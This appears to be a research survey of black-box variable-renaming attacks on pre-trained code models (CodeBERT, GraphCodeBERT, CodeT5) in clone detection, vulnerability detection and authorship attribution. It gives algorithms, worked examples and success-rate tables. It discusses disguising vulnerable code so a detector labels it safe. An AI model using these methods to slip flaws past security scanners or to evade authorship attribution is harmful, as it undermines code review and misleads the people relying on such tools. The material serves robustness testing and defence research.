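# Adversarial robustness of pre-trained code models in clone detection, vulnerability detection and authorship attribution

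## The models, the three tasks and what counts as an attack

A code classifier is a neural network that takes program text as input and returns a category. Software engineers use, or hope to use, such classifiers to find security flaws, spot duplicate functions and work out who wrote a program. A classifier's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answers stay the same when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does.

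The idea of an adversarial attack comes from image recognition, where changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a model assigns. Source code does not allow that kind of change. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) point out in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* that code is discrete and has to obey a strict grammar. An attacker has to replace a whole name or statement, and the result must still be a valid program that behaves as before.

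Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, published the first attacks on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two networks that learn from millions of functions before anyone adapts them to a particular task. Their method, ALERT, does nothing but rename variables. One of their examples is a very short C function:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
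}
```

ALERT renames the parameter `buffer` to `queue` in both places where it occurs and leaves the type `Buffer`, the field `offset` and the function's name unchanged. The function still reports whether the offset is zero, and the parameter's name does not affect the instructions a compiler produces. A classifier built on CodeBERT classified the original function correctly but misclassified the renamed version.

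### CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5

In pre-training, a network learns from a large body of code without manual labels. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of one task. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are all trained this way. They are Transformers, networks in which each layer recomputes the vector for every token (a word, symbol or piece of a word) using the vectors of other tokens.

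Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave CodeBERT the architecture of RoBERTa, a model of English text, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on 2.1 million GitHub functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, using two objectives. In masked language modelling, CodeBERT predicts the hidden 15% of tokens in a function and its documentation from the visible ones. The loss is the sum of −log p(hidden token | visible tokens) over the hidden positions. In replaced token detection, small auxiliary language models fill hidden positions with plausible alternatives, and CodeBERT labels every position as original or replaced. The training code is in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, but not C, although the usual vulnerability detection task consists entirely of C functions.

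Both exercises train a network to learn which names tend to appear in which surroundings. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmark tasks for code models, gave early evidence of how much CodeBERT depends on names. It replaced the function and variable names in Python programs with placeholders such as `func` and `arg0`, then tested code search, in which a model has to find the function that matches an English description. CodeBERT's score fell from 0.869 to 0.507 on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.809 to 0.419. A drop is no surprise in code search, where names are informative because the description and the function often share words, but it is harder to justify in a task that concerns only what the code does.

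In *GraphCodeBERT*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) started from CodeBERT's released parameters and added a second kind of input, each function's data flow, which is a graph that records where the value of every variable comes from. To build the graph, they parse the function, list the occurrences of its variables, and draw an edge from one occurrence to another whenever the second takes its value from the first. For the statement `v = max_value - min_value`, two edges run into `v`, one from each variable on the right. The full input is the comment, the code and the list of variable nodes, with up to 512 tokens and 128 nodes.

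The graph affects the model through attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how much each position draws on every other position. Guo and colleagues add a term to each attention score before normalising. The term is 0 where a connection is allowed and minus infinity where it is forbidden, which makes the attention weight zero. A variable node may attend only to itself, the nodes its value comes from and the code token where the variable appears. Pre-training keeps the masked-token task, drops replaced token detection and adds two tasks on the graph. In the first, the edges connected to 20% of the nodes are hidden and the network must restore them. In the second, the network must predict which code token a node belongs to.

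Renaming a variable leaves the edges of the data-flow graph unchanged, which could help GraphCodeBERT withstand renaming better than CodeBERT does. But GraphCodeBERT also receives the names, both in the code and in the graph's list of nodes, so it can still rely on them instead of the graph. To show what data flow contributes, Guo and colleagues paired the comment "Return sum value of an array" with a function that computes a sum `a` and a mean `b`, then changed `return a` to `return b`. GraphCodeBERT's probability that the comment and code match fell from 0.66 to 0.46, while that of a version without data flow fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. This is one hand-picked case, and it measures sensitivity to a real change of meaning rather than robustness to adversarial attacks, which leave the meaning unchanged.

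CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoders, which turn an input into vectors. *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines an encoder with a decoder, which produces output one token at a time, so the same network can both classify and write code. During pre-training, the network learns to tell which tokens are identifiers, the names that developers give to variables and functions, and to recover them after masking. It also learns to generate code from comments and comments from code. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), which describes a later system that reuses the encoder, reports that CodeT5 was pre-trained on 8.35 million snippets and has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. Wang and colleagues present the attention to developers' names as an advantage, and it probably is one on ordinary code, but it could work against the model when an attacker picks the names.

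The attack literature also includes two other models, CodeGPT and PLBART. CodeGPT, which Lu and colleagues released with CodeXGLUE, is a decoder-only model with 124 million parameters that follows GPT-2's design and was trained on Python and Java code. PLBART, introduced in *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation* (Ahmad, Chakraborty et al., 2021), is an encoder-decoder with about 140 million parameters. It was trained to restore corrupted Java and Python functions and corrupted Stack Overflow posts.

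Far larger language models have since overtaken all five. Researchers still test the older models because they are free to download, take little compute to query repeatedly, and have years of published results for comparison. New systems such as *CodeT5-RNN* also build on them.

### From program text to class probabilities

A tokeniser first splits the program into sub-tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries for CodeBERT. A common word may stay whole, while `index2dict`, an example from Yang and colleagues, becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Splitting names this way lets the model represent any variable name, but a long, unusual name takes up several positions in the input. Yang and colleagues note that this alone can change the output considerably.

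CodeBERT accepts at most 512 positions, and code beyond the limit does not affect the prediction. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with the full 512, a longer input than the CodeXGLUE settings allow, and got slightly higher accuracy than Lu and colleagues reported. When a task involves two programs, they share the 512 positions, with a separator between them.

A special marker stands at the front of the input. After the last layer its vector, which has 768 components, serves as a summary of the whole sequence. In the set-up of Lu and colleagues for vulnerability detection, a small two-layer network turns this vector into one score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

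p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability. Other architectures take the summary vector from a different place. With PLBART, for example, Ahmad and colleagues feed the program to both the encoder and the decoder and classify from the last token's vector in the final decoder layer.

Renaming `buffer` to `queue` changes the input in two places. Attention spreads the change to the other positions, including the marker at the front, and this changes the scores. The attack succeeds if the scores shift enough for another class to score highest. Accuracy counts a correct answer the same at 51% confidence as at 99%, although the 51% answer is likely to be much easier to overturn.

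### The three tasks and their data

In clone detection, the model predicts whether two Java methods do the same thing. The standard source is BigCloneBench, which contains more than six million true clone pairs and 260,000 false pairs, all drawn from ten common functionalities. The version in CodeXGLUE has over 900,000 training pairs and over 400,000 test pairs. An attack calls the model many times for each example, so a test set of that size is impractical. Yang and colleagues therefore balanced true and false pairs one to one and randomly sampled 90,102 pairs for training, 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing.

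In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a C function contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The data are 27,318 functions from FFmpeg, a library for processing video, and QEMU, which emulates computer hardware. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) presented a graph neural network of the same name for finding vulnerable functions, and later researchers also use the name for the dataset. The labels come from commits, the recorded changes in the two projects. Zhou and colleagues collected commits related to security, labelled them by hand and extracted the functions. They published no official split, so Lu and colleagues shuffled the functions and divided them 80/10/10, and Yang and colleagues kept that division.

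Authorship attribution is the task of identifying which of a fixed set of programmers wrote a given Python file. The files come from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The original collection has ten files from each of 70 authors, but Yang and colleagues found that some were written in C++ and removed them. That left 660 files, or 66 authors at ten files each. They used 528 for training and 132 for testing, with no validation set.

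Yang and colleagues measured the clean accuracies below (accuracies on unaltered test programs) for the models they then attacked.

| Task | Input | Output | Train / validation / test | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | two Java methods | clone or not | 90,102 / 4,000 / 4,000 | 96.97% | 97.36% |
| Vulnerability detection | one C function | vulnerable or not | 21,854 / 2,732 / 2,732 | 63.76% | 63.65% |
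| Authorship attribution | one Python file | one of 66 authors | 528 / none / 132 | 90.35% | 89.48% |

CodeBERT is much less accurate on vulnerability detection, the middle row, than on the other two tasks. Its accuracy is below 64%, while random guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%. Pre-training helps little here. On the same data, Lu and colleagues got 62.08% from CodeBERT and 60.69% from TextCNN, a simple convolutional network. An attack on vulnerability detection therefore targets a model that is already wrong about more than a third of the functions. In clone detection and authorship attribution, the model is nearly always right before the attack, at least according to the datasets' labels, which contain some errors.

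Several later studies reused this material. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sample of clone pairs, though some vulnerability detection comparisons use the OWASP and Juliet test suites. Tian and colleagues adopted all five classification tasks from two earlier attack papers, one of them by Yang and colleagues.

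### Adversarial examples and the attack success rate

Write M for the target model, the fine-tuned classifier under attack. Let x be a program with true label y, and M(x) the class that the model predicts. Putting together the definitions of Du and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues, an altered program x′ is an adversarial example for x if four conditions hold:

1. M(x) = y, so the model was right about the original.
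2. M(x′) ≠ y, so it is wrong about the altered version.
3. x′ obeys the syntax of its programming language.
4. x′ has the same behaviour as x and returns the same results for the same inputs.

The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes. If the model had already misclassified `buffer_empty`, a second error after the renaming would not be evidence about robustness. The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because a single function from QEMU cannot run without the rest of QEMU. Attack designers therefore rely on edits that should be safe by construction. Yang and colleagues rename only local variables, defined within the snippet, and only to valid names that do not already occur in the code. Renaming `buffer` to `queue` follows these rules.

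Yang and colleagues also require the altered program to look natural to a human developer, which the four conditions do not guarantee. In their example, MHM, an earlier attack that draws new names at random from a large fixed collection, also fooled the model on `buffer_empty` by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The result compiles and behaves exactly as before, but few programmers would choose that name for a buffer. Du and colleagues, like Tian and colleagues, leave naturalness out of the formal definition and assess it on its own. This is more useful because it keeps the question of how often a model fails separate from whether anyone would plausibly write the program on which it fails.

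The usual measure of an attack is its success rate. Yang and colleagues define it over a set X of test programs:

attack success rate = |{x ∈ X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|

where x′ is the version of x that the attack produces. Everything depends on what belongs to X. The set contains only programs that the model classifies correctly and that have at least one local variable to rename. Programs that the model gets wrong do not count, and neither do programs that offer a renaming attack nothing to work with.

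Suppose that a model classifies 64 of 100 test programs correctly, that 60 of those 64 have a local variable, and that the attack overturns the predictions for 30 of those 60. The attack success rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Robust accuracy, the share of all test programs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, is 34%, because 64 minus 30 leaves 34 correct predictions. Converting one figure to the other requires the clean accuracy and the number of correctly classified programs that have a local variable.

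The size of X also varies greatly between tasks. Given CodeBERT's clean accuracies, X contains at most about 3,880 clone pairs, 1,740 C functions and 119 Python files. In authorship attribution, a single file therefore changes the success rate by at least about 0.8 percentage points, so small differences between attacks on that task deserve little weight.

An attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the model. If ALERT finds no replacement name that makes the model misclassify a function, a more thorough search might still find one, so the rate is best read as a lower limit on the share of correct predictions that rewriting the code could overturn.

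### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit programs and see the model's outputs. Most work on pre-trained code models uses black-box attacks. Yang and colleagues argue that companies usually run their models on remote servers, where outsiders can query them but cannot access their parameters. Du and colleagues give the same reason and add that a white-box attack tends to fit one particular architecture, which makes it poorly suited to comparing models. An earlier white-box method for renaming variables also faced a technical obstacle, because it required an input encoding that CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT do not use.

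A black-box attacker can still have a good deal of information. Yang and colleagues assume that the model returns its confidence along with its label, and ALERT depends on this. If renaming `buffer` to one candidate lowers the confidence in the correct class from 90% to 70%, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the label stayed the same. A service that returned only labels would not reveal this. ALERT also uses the public, pre-trained model on which the target is based to generate plausible new names. The number of queries matters too, because a remote service may charge for them, limit them or flag them as suspicious.

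Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack, such as ALERT, succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. The distinction makes little difference in a two-class task such as clone detection, where the only wrong answer for a clone pair is "non-clone". It matters much more when the model has to choose among 66 authors. A programmer who wants to stay anonymous needs the model to name anyone else, but one who wants to frame a colleague needs it to name that colleague, which is presumably much harder.

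Researchers attack these models for two reasons. The first is security, and Du and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves a vulnerability in the code but disguises it so that the model labels the function safe. The second is testing, and Tian and colleagues describe adversarial examples as revealing "faults" in a model, with no attacker involved. The untargeted success rate suits testing better because it counts a safe function mislabelled as vulnerable the same as a vulnerable function mislabelled as safe. Only the second error would help someone trying to get a flaw past a scanner.

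## Attack experiments that only rename variables

Renaming variables is about the safest way to change a program without breaking it, but there are many possible combinations of names. If a function has five variables, and each can keep its name or take one of 30 others, there are 31⁵, or about 29 million, combinations. An attacker who pays for queries can try a few hundred of them, perhaps a few thousand. A renaming attack therefore needs a set of candidate names and a search method for choosing which variable to rename next and which name to try. Later attacks often changed both the candidate names and the search method, so a higher success rate may come from better names rather than a better search.

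### MHM and its acceptance rule

MHM, the attack that renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, is older than any attack on CodeBERT. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, designed it for earlier kinds of neural network. The letters stand for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier. Metropolis-Hastings is a statistical method for drawing samples from a probability distribution by taking random steps. From the current point x it proposes a move to a new point x′, and it accepts the move with probability

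α(x′|x) = min{1, π(x′) Q(x|x′) / (π(x) Q(x′|x))}

where π is the distribution to sample from and Q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x.

In MHM, each point x is a version of a program. Zhang, Li and colleagues set π(x) to zero for any version that breaks the rules of the language, and otherwise make it proportional to 1 − C(x)[y], where C(x)[y] is the classifier's confidence in the correct class y. The sampler is therefore more likely to pick versions for which this confidence is low.

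To build a proposal, MHM picks at random one of the variables or functions that the program declares, picks a new name at random from a sample of the vocabulary, and makes the replacement everywhere. It never picks a name that the program already declares. All names have the same chance of selection, and a second renaming can always undo the first, so Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the two Q terms as equal. They cancel, which leaves

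α ≈ min{1, (1 − C(x′)[y]) / (1 − C(x)[y])}

Suppose that a new name lowers the confidence in the correct class from 90% to 80%. The ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always accepts the change. If a name raises the confidence from 80% to 90%, the ratio is 0.5, and MHM still accepts it half the time. Accepting some changes that raise the confidence lets the search leave a combination of names that no single renaming can improve. However, MHM does not use earlier results to identify which variables matter, so its proposals stay equally random throughout the search.

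The original tests of MHM used C and C++ programs from a programming website, and the classifier had to identify which of 104 problems each program solved. On 1,000 correctly classified programs per model, MHM succeeded on 71.3% against an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads tokens in order, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees. A genetic attack borrowed from natural-language research misled the LSTM more often, at 92.5%, but only 11.1% of its altered programs were valid, so its success rate was 10.3% when only valid programs were counted.

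In one successful attack, MHM changed the classifier's predicted problem by renaming the variable `sushu`, the romanised Chinese word for "prime number", to `maxindex`. A classifier can evidently learn to associate `sushu` with prime-number problems without using the program's arithmetic. Zhang, Li and colleagues call such a name a non-robust feature, meaning that it helps prediction on ordinary data but stops helping once someone can alter it.

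### How ALERT finds and ranks names

MHM does not take a name's meaning into account. To find more plausible replacements, Yang and colleagues used the masked-token prediction that CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT learned in pre-training.

For each sub-token of a name such as `index2dict`, the pre-trained model produces a ranked list of tokens that would fit in the same place. ALERT combines the suggestions into whole names. It then puts each new name into the program and runs the pre-trained model again to get an embedding for every sub-token of the name, which is a vector that depends on the surrounding code as well as on the token. Joining these vectors end to end gives one long vector u for the new name, and the same procedure gives a vector v for the original. ALERT compares them by cosine similarity:

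cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. This comparison matters because a name can suit the surrounding code and still mean something different from the original. In the experiments, ALERT generated 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and kept the 30 most similar. It then merged the lists for all occurrences and removed duplicates, language keywords and invalid names. These steps require no queries to the target because they run on the public pre-trained model.

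Next, ALERT decides which variable to attack first. It replaces one occurrence of a variable with a marker for an unknown token and measures how far the target model's confidence in the correct class falls. For the token at position i in a program c with correct class y, the importance score is

IS_i = M(c)[y] − M(c*₋ᵢ)[y]

where M(c)[y] is the target's confidence in y and c*₋ᵢ is the program with position i hidden. A variable's overall importance score adds up the scores at all the positions where it occurs:

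OIS_var = Σ_{i ∈ var[pos]} IS_i

A variable that matters little in any one place can still score high if it appears often. Yang and colleagues liken this score to the gradient in a white-box attack. Renaming the highest-scoring variable first should reduce the number of queries and altered names.

### A greedy search, then a genetic one

The following C function has three variables that ALERT could rename. The confidence figures in this example are invented.

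```c
int last(int *data, int len)
{
    int pos = len - 1;
    return data[pos];
}
```

Suppose a vulnerability detector correctly labels the function safe with confidence 0.90. Hiding the two occurrences of `data` one at a time lowers the confidence to 0.86 and 0.80, so the variable's overall score is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. The same test gives 0.09 for `len` and 0 for `pos`. ALERT will change `data` first, then `len`, then `pos`.

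The greedy search tries every candidate for `data`. In this example, `values` lowers the confidence to 0.74 and `array` lowers it to 0.70. Neither changes the label, so the search keeps `array`, which lowered the confidence more, and moves on to `len`. The best candidate for `len` is `size`, which lowers the confidence to 0.58. The best for `pos` is then `idx`, which lowers it to 0.55. No variables are left to rename and the label is still "safe", so the greedy search has failed.

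ALERT now starts a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of solutions and combines and alters them over many rounds. A solution, or chromosome, is a list that gives each original variable its current name. The first population reuses what the greedy search found, with one chromosome for each variable:

- ⟨data: array, len: len, pos: pos⟩
- ⟨data: data, len: size, pos: pos⟩
- ⟨data: data, len: len, pos: idx⟩

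New chromosomes come from crossover with probability 0.7 and from mutation otherwise. Crossover picks a random point in one chromosome and replaces everything after it with the matching part of another. For example, if it cuts the chromosome containing `array` after the first entry and takes the rest from the one containing `size`, the result is ⟨data: array, len: size, pos: pos⟩. Mutation replaces the name in a random entry with a random one from that variable's candidate list. If it changes `array` to `values`, the result is ⟨data: values, len: size, pos: pos⟩.

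| Stage | `data` becomes | `len` becomes | `pos` becomes | Confidence in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | data | len | pos | 0.90 |
| Greedy, one variable changed | array | len | pos | 0.70 |
| Greedy, two changed | array | size | pos | 0.58 |
| Greedy, three changed | array | size | idx | 0.55 |
| Genetic, after crossover | array | size | pos | 0.58 |
| Genetic, after mutation | values | size | pos | 0.46 |

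The last version succeeds because, with two classes, a confidence below 0.5 means the model predicts the other label. The greedy search could not reach this version because it had dropped `values` at the start. `array` worked better alone, but `values` works better together with `size`.

A chromosome's fitness is the drop in confidence that it causes:

fitness = M(T)[y] − M(T′)[y]

where T is the original program and T′ the renamed one. The mutated version has fitness 0.90 − 0.46 = 0.44. Each round produces 64 children, merges them with the existing population and keeps only the fittest, so that the population stays as large as the number of variables. The number of rounds is at most ten or five times the number of variables, whichever is larger. For `last` that allows 15 rounds and 960 children, which shows how quickly the genetic stage can use up queries.

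### ALERT's results on the three tasks

Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with MHM-NS, a version of MHM that draws names from ALERT's list of natural candidates. They allowed MHM-NS 100 iterations, with 30 sampled names in each. In an earlier trial on 5% of the vulnerability test data, more than 95% of MHM's successes came before the hundredth iteration. The table gives attack success rates, including those of the greedy search alone.

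| Target model | Task | MHM-NS | Greedy search only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| CodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
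| GraphCodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

ALERT and MHM-NS choose from the same candidate names, so the difference in their results comes from how they search. ALERT outperforms MHM-NS in all six cases, by 4.54 to 29.36 percentage points. It also changes fewer variables and makes 49.62% fewer queries.

Most of the gain comes from the greedy stage. On CodeBERT, it adds an average of 9.31 points to MHM-NS's success rate, and the genetic stage adds another 4.76. The greedy stage alone needs 82.57% fewer queries than MHM-NS, and adding the genetic stage nearly triples the number of queries. An attacker with a tight query limit might reasonably leave it off. The authorship attribution percentages are all consistent with a set of 109 files. With that set size, the genetic stage's gain on this task would be six files on CodeBERT and 16 on GraphCodeBERT.

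GraphCodeBERT resists ALERT better than CodeBERT only in clone detection. ALERT's success rate against GraphCodeBERT is 23 percentage points higher than against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection and 26 points higher in authorship attribution. GraphCodeBERT's data-flow graph evidently does not stop it from relying on variable names.

ALERT's way of generating names also limits which models it can attack. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) applied it to five pre-trained encoders and recorded success rates of 67% to 80%, against 18% to 25% for renamings produced with GPT-4. The paper attributes the difference to ALERT's access to the target's internal representations. It also reports that ALERT could not run against DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, two larger models whose pre-training did not include filling in masked tokens. An attacker could get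 around this by using another model to propose the names. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar, using CodeBERT's masked-token prediction to build candidate lists for a benchmark that also includes CodeT5.

### Changing the order and the search

Two attacks in Du and colleagues' comparison combine the same steps differently. WIR-Random, named after "word importance rank", replaces each identifier with `UNK` and ranks the identifiers by how much the model's output probability changes. It then replaces them in that order with randomly chosen names. ACCENT, which its designers tested on code summarisation, takes the names closest to the original by cosine distance as candidates. It chooses both the identifier and its replacement by comparing the model's scores before and after each substitution. Du and colleagues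 gave each attack 30 candidates per identifier and removed ACCENT's limit on how many identifiers it could change.

Du and colleagues found that replacing identifiers inside `for` and `if` statements misled models most often, though the best statement types differed between classification and summarisation. Their own attack, BeamAttack, groups a program's identifiers by statement type and starts with the groups most likely to succeed on the task at hand, rather than searching through all the identifiers at once.

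Following that order, it uses beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step, while a greedy search keeps only one. In the `last` example, a beam of width two would keep both `array` and `values` after the first variable. Trying `size` with each would then find the successful pair, `values` and `size`, without a genetic stage. However, each further variable needs tests on two versions of the program instead of one, and the search can still discard a pair that looks poor at the start. Du and colleagues report higher success rates than ALERT's with fewer queries.

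Greedy and beam searches discard most of the information from their failed attempts. Huang, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, built ITGen to use that information. It represents each version of a program as a bit vector, a string of zeros and ones. For `last`, the vector could have one bit for every possible replacement, set to one if the version contains it. ITGen then applies Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good solutions when each test takes a lot of time or computation. In general, the method fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how untried solutions would perform. It then tests a promising one on the real target and refits the model with the new result. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, describe ITGen's version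 as discrete Bayesian optimisation, since names do not vary continuously.

ITGen can therefore use failed queries. If the combination of `array` and `size` leaves the confidence at 0.58, that result informs the prediction for every other combination that includes either name. The search can also change several variables at once, so it does not have to choose a name for `data` before trying names for `len`.

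Huang and colleagues report that ITGen improved the attack success rate by an average of 47.98% over ALERT and 69.70% over BeamAttack across nine models. These are presumably relative gains, not percentage points. The average covers both classification and text-generation tasks, so it does not show how well ITGen does on any one of the three tasks here. Duan and colleagues reran ITGen on clone detection, the only task for which its released code works. Averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, ITGen succeeded on 20.65% of the attacked examples and ALERT on 17.85%. This relative gain of about 16% is much smaller than the one in the original evaluation, although the models and tasks differ. ITGen was also among the attacks that needed the fewest queries and the least running time in the rerun, which may be the stronger argument for it.

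### RNNS and a larger stock of names

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, thought that ALERT's short lists of similar names limited its success. Their attack, RNNS, collects every variable name in the task's dataset. With so many names, and a query needed to test each one, RNNS tries to predict which are worth testing.

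It first turns every name into a vector with an encoder E, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained separately on public code. Names with similar uses should get nearby vectors. This step does not use the target model.

RNNS then ranks the program's variables by what it calls uncertainty. It replaces a variable with each of 16 fixed trial names, between one and five characters long, and records the target's probabilities for all C classes. The score is the average variance of those probabilities:

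uncertainty_var = (1/C) Σᵢ variance(Pⁱ_var)

where Pⁱ_var is the set of 16 probabilities for class i. A variable whose name makes no difference to the output scores near zero and goes to the back of the queue. This ranking costs more than ALERT's on a short function. For `last`, RNNS needs 48 queries to rank three variables, and ALERT needs one for the original and six for the hidden occurrences.

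For each variable in turn, RNNS searches from a moving point in the vector space called the seed. It starts with the original name's own vector and tests the names nearest to it. After it finds a name that lowers the confidence, it works out the direction of the step from the previous best name to the new one:

Δe = E(sub_cur) − E(sub_pre)

It blends that step into a running average of earlier steps, and places the next seed a little further along:

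Δe_smo ← (1 − α) Δe_smo + α Δe

e_seed = E(sub_cur) + Δe_smo

with α set to 0.2. If moving from `len` to `size` lowered the confidence, the next seed lies slightly beyond `size` in the same direction. The running average works like momentum and keeps one odd result from turning the search around. RNNS gets something like a gradient this way, using nothing but the target's outputs.

At each seed, RNNS tests the 60 nearest names whose cosine similarity to the original name exceeds 0.85 and whose length differs from the original's by fewer than four characters. The length condition would rule out replacing `buffer` with the 21-character `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. RNNS runs up to six rounds for each variable, so a single variable can use up to 360 queries.

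Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared RNNS with ALERT and MHM on the three tasks, and here they let MHM use its own unnatural names. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the average number of queries per program in brackets.

| Task | Target model | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 52.29% (1,080) | 50.51% (862) | 69.18% (588) |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 74.29% (622) | 75.19% (540) | 81.63% (405) |
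| Vulnerability detection | CodeT5 | 76.66% (721) | 86.51% (344) | 89.45% (344) |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 28.67% (2,155) | 39.66% (972) | 46.50% (666) |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 10.40% (1,467) | 9.58% (491) | 41.28% (1,122) |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 29.20% (2,360) | 38.79% (1,069) | 39.61% (896) |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 34.98% (683) | 64.70% (775) | 73.39% (1,030) |
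| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 58.82% (1,227) | 75.49% (632) | 80.39% (697) |
| Authorship attribution | CodeT5 | 64.95% (1,078) | 66.97% (716) | 71.79% (970) |

RNNS has the highest success rate in every row and in all nine comparisons on three other datasets. In authorship attribution, however, MHM or ALERT used fewer queries than RNNS against each of the three models.

GraphCodeBERT's result in clone detection changes the most between ALERT and RNNS. Under ALERT it seems much more robust than CodeBERT, with an attack success rate of 10% compared with 29%. Under RNNS the two models are only five points apart, so much of GraphCodeBERT's apparent robustness came from the weakness of ALERT. CodeT5, which was trained to pay particular attention to identifiers, is the easiest of the three models to mislead in vulnerability detection, whichever attack is used. In clone detection,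 it resists RNNS about as well as the others.

RNNS makes fairly small changes. Its successful attacks renamed an average of 3.5 to 3.7 variables across the six datasets, depending on the model, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for MHM and 5.7 to 6.3 for ALERT. On the three tasks covered here, its new names differed in length from the old ones by about two to two and a half characters, compared with five to seven for MHM and under one and a half for ALERT. These figures measure how much of the text changed, not whether a developer would find the changes natural.

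When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed RNNS's limits on similarity and length, its success rates rose by between about 2 and 7 points in vulnerability and clone detection, and by 11 to 18 points in authorship attribution. For authorship attribution on CodeBERT, the success rate reached 91.74% and the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448. One plausible reason for the larger increase in authorship attribution is that the substitute names come from the contest files. A name that another contestant habitually used may lead the model to attribute the code to that person, and a strict similarity limit would often exclude that name.

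RNNS had a success rate of 73.39% when it could make CodeBERT name any wrong author, but only 6.4% when it had to make the model name one particular author out of 66. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also note that RNNS does not go back to an earlier step when the confidence rises, and that its settings, such as α, need manual tuning.

### Separating the names from the search

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also ran two general text-attack algorithms on the same stock of names, which helps show how much of RNNS's advantage comes from its search. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. Against CodeBERT it reached 63.63% in vulnerability detection and 52.29% in authorship attribution. Both figures are below RNNS's but well above ALERT's 52.29% and 34.98%. However, PSO needed around 4,000 queries per program. LSH, which uses hashing to group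 similar candidates and save queries, needed fewer queries than RNNS but reached only 26.62% and 19.26%. The larger stock of names seems to explain a good part of the gain over ALERT, and RNNS's search makes that stock practical to use.

Wen and colleagues compared several search methods using the same set of natural names. No method was best in every case. Averaged over three models and four tasks (the fourth is recognising which problem a program solves), the genetic algorithm succeeded on 49.28% of programs, beam search on 46.10%, RNNS on 45.76%, greedy search on 45.14% and MHM on 38.0%. The genetic algorithm beat greedy search by about four points but used more than six times as many queries. RNNS's large lead disappeared in this test. However, Wen and colleagues describe their version of RNNS as combining its variable ranking with an ordinary greedy search, so the result is a fair test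 of the ranking but probably not of the moving seed.

Whether natural names make an attack more successful also depends on the task. Wen and colleagues repeated the greedy search with random strings as names. This lowered the average success rate across the three models from 15.16% to 3.72% in clone detection, but raised it from 61.19% to 69.41% in vulnerability detection. The rate hardly changed in authorship attribution. The searches over random strings used far fewer queries, so the comparison is not quite even, and the clone detection result might improve with more attempts. Still, the results show that stranger names don't always make stronger attacks. In clone detection, a misleading name may do more harm than a meaningless one because the model is comparing two methods and could discount a string that resembles nothing in either.

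Results also vary when different researchers run the same attack on newly fine-tuned models. ALERT's success rate against GraphCodeBERT in clone detection was 7.96% in its original evaluation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured 10.40%, and *XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants, reports 21.02%. Against CodeBERT on the same task, ALERT's original evaluation found 27.79%, while *XOXO* reports 19.32% ± 6.15 points. A difference of three or four points between attacks in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

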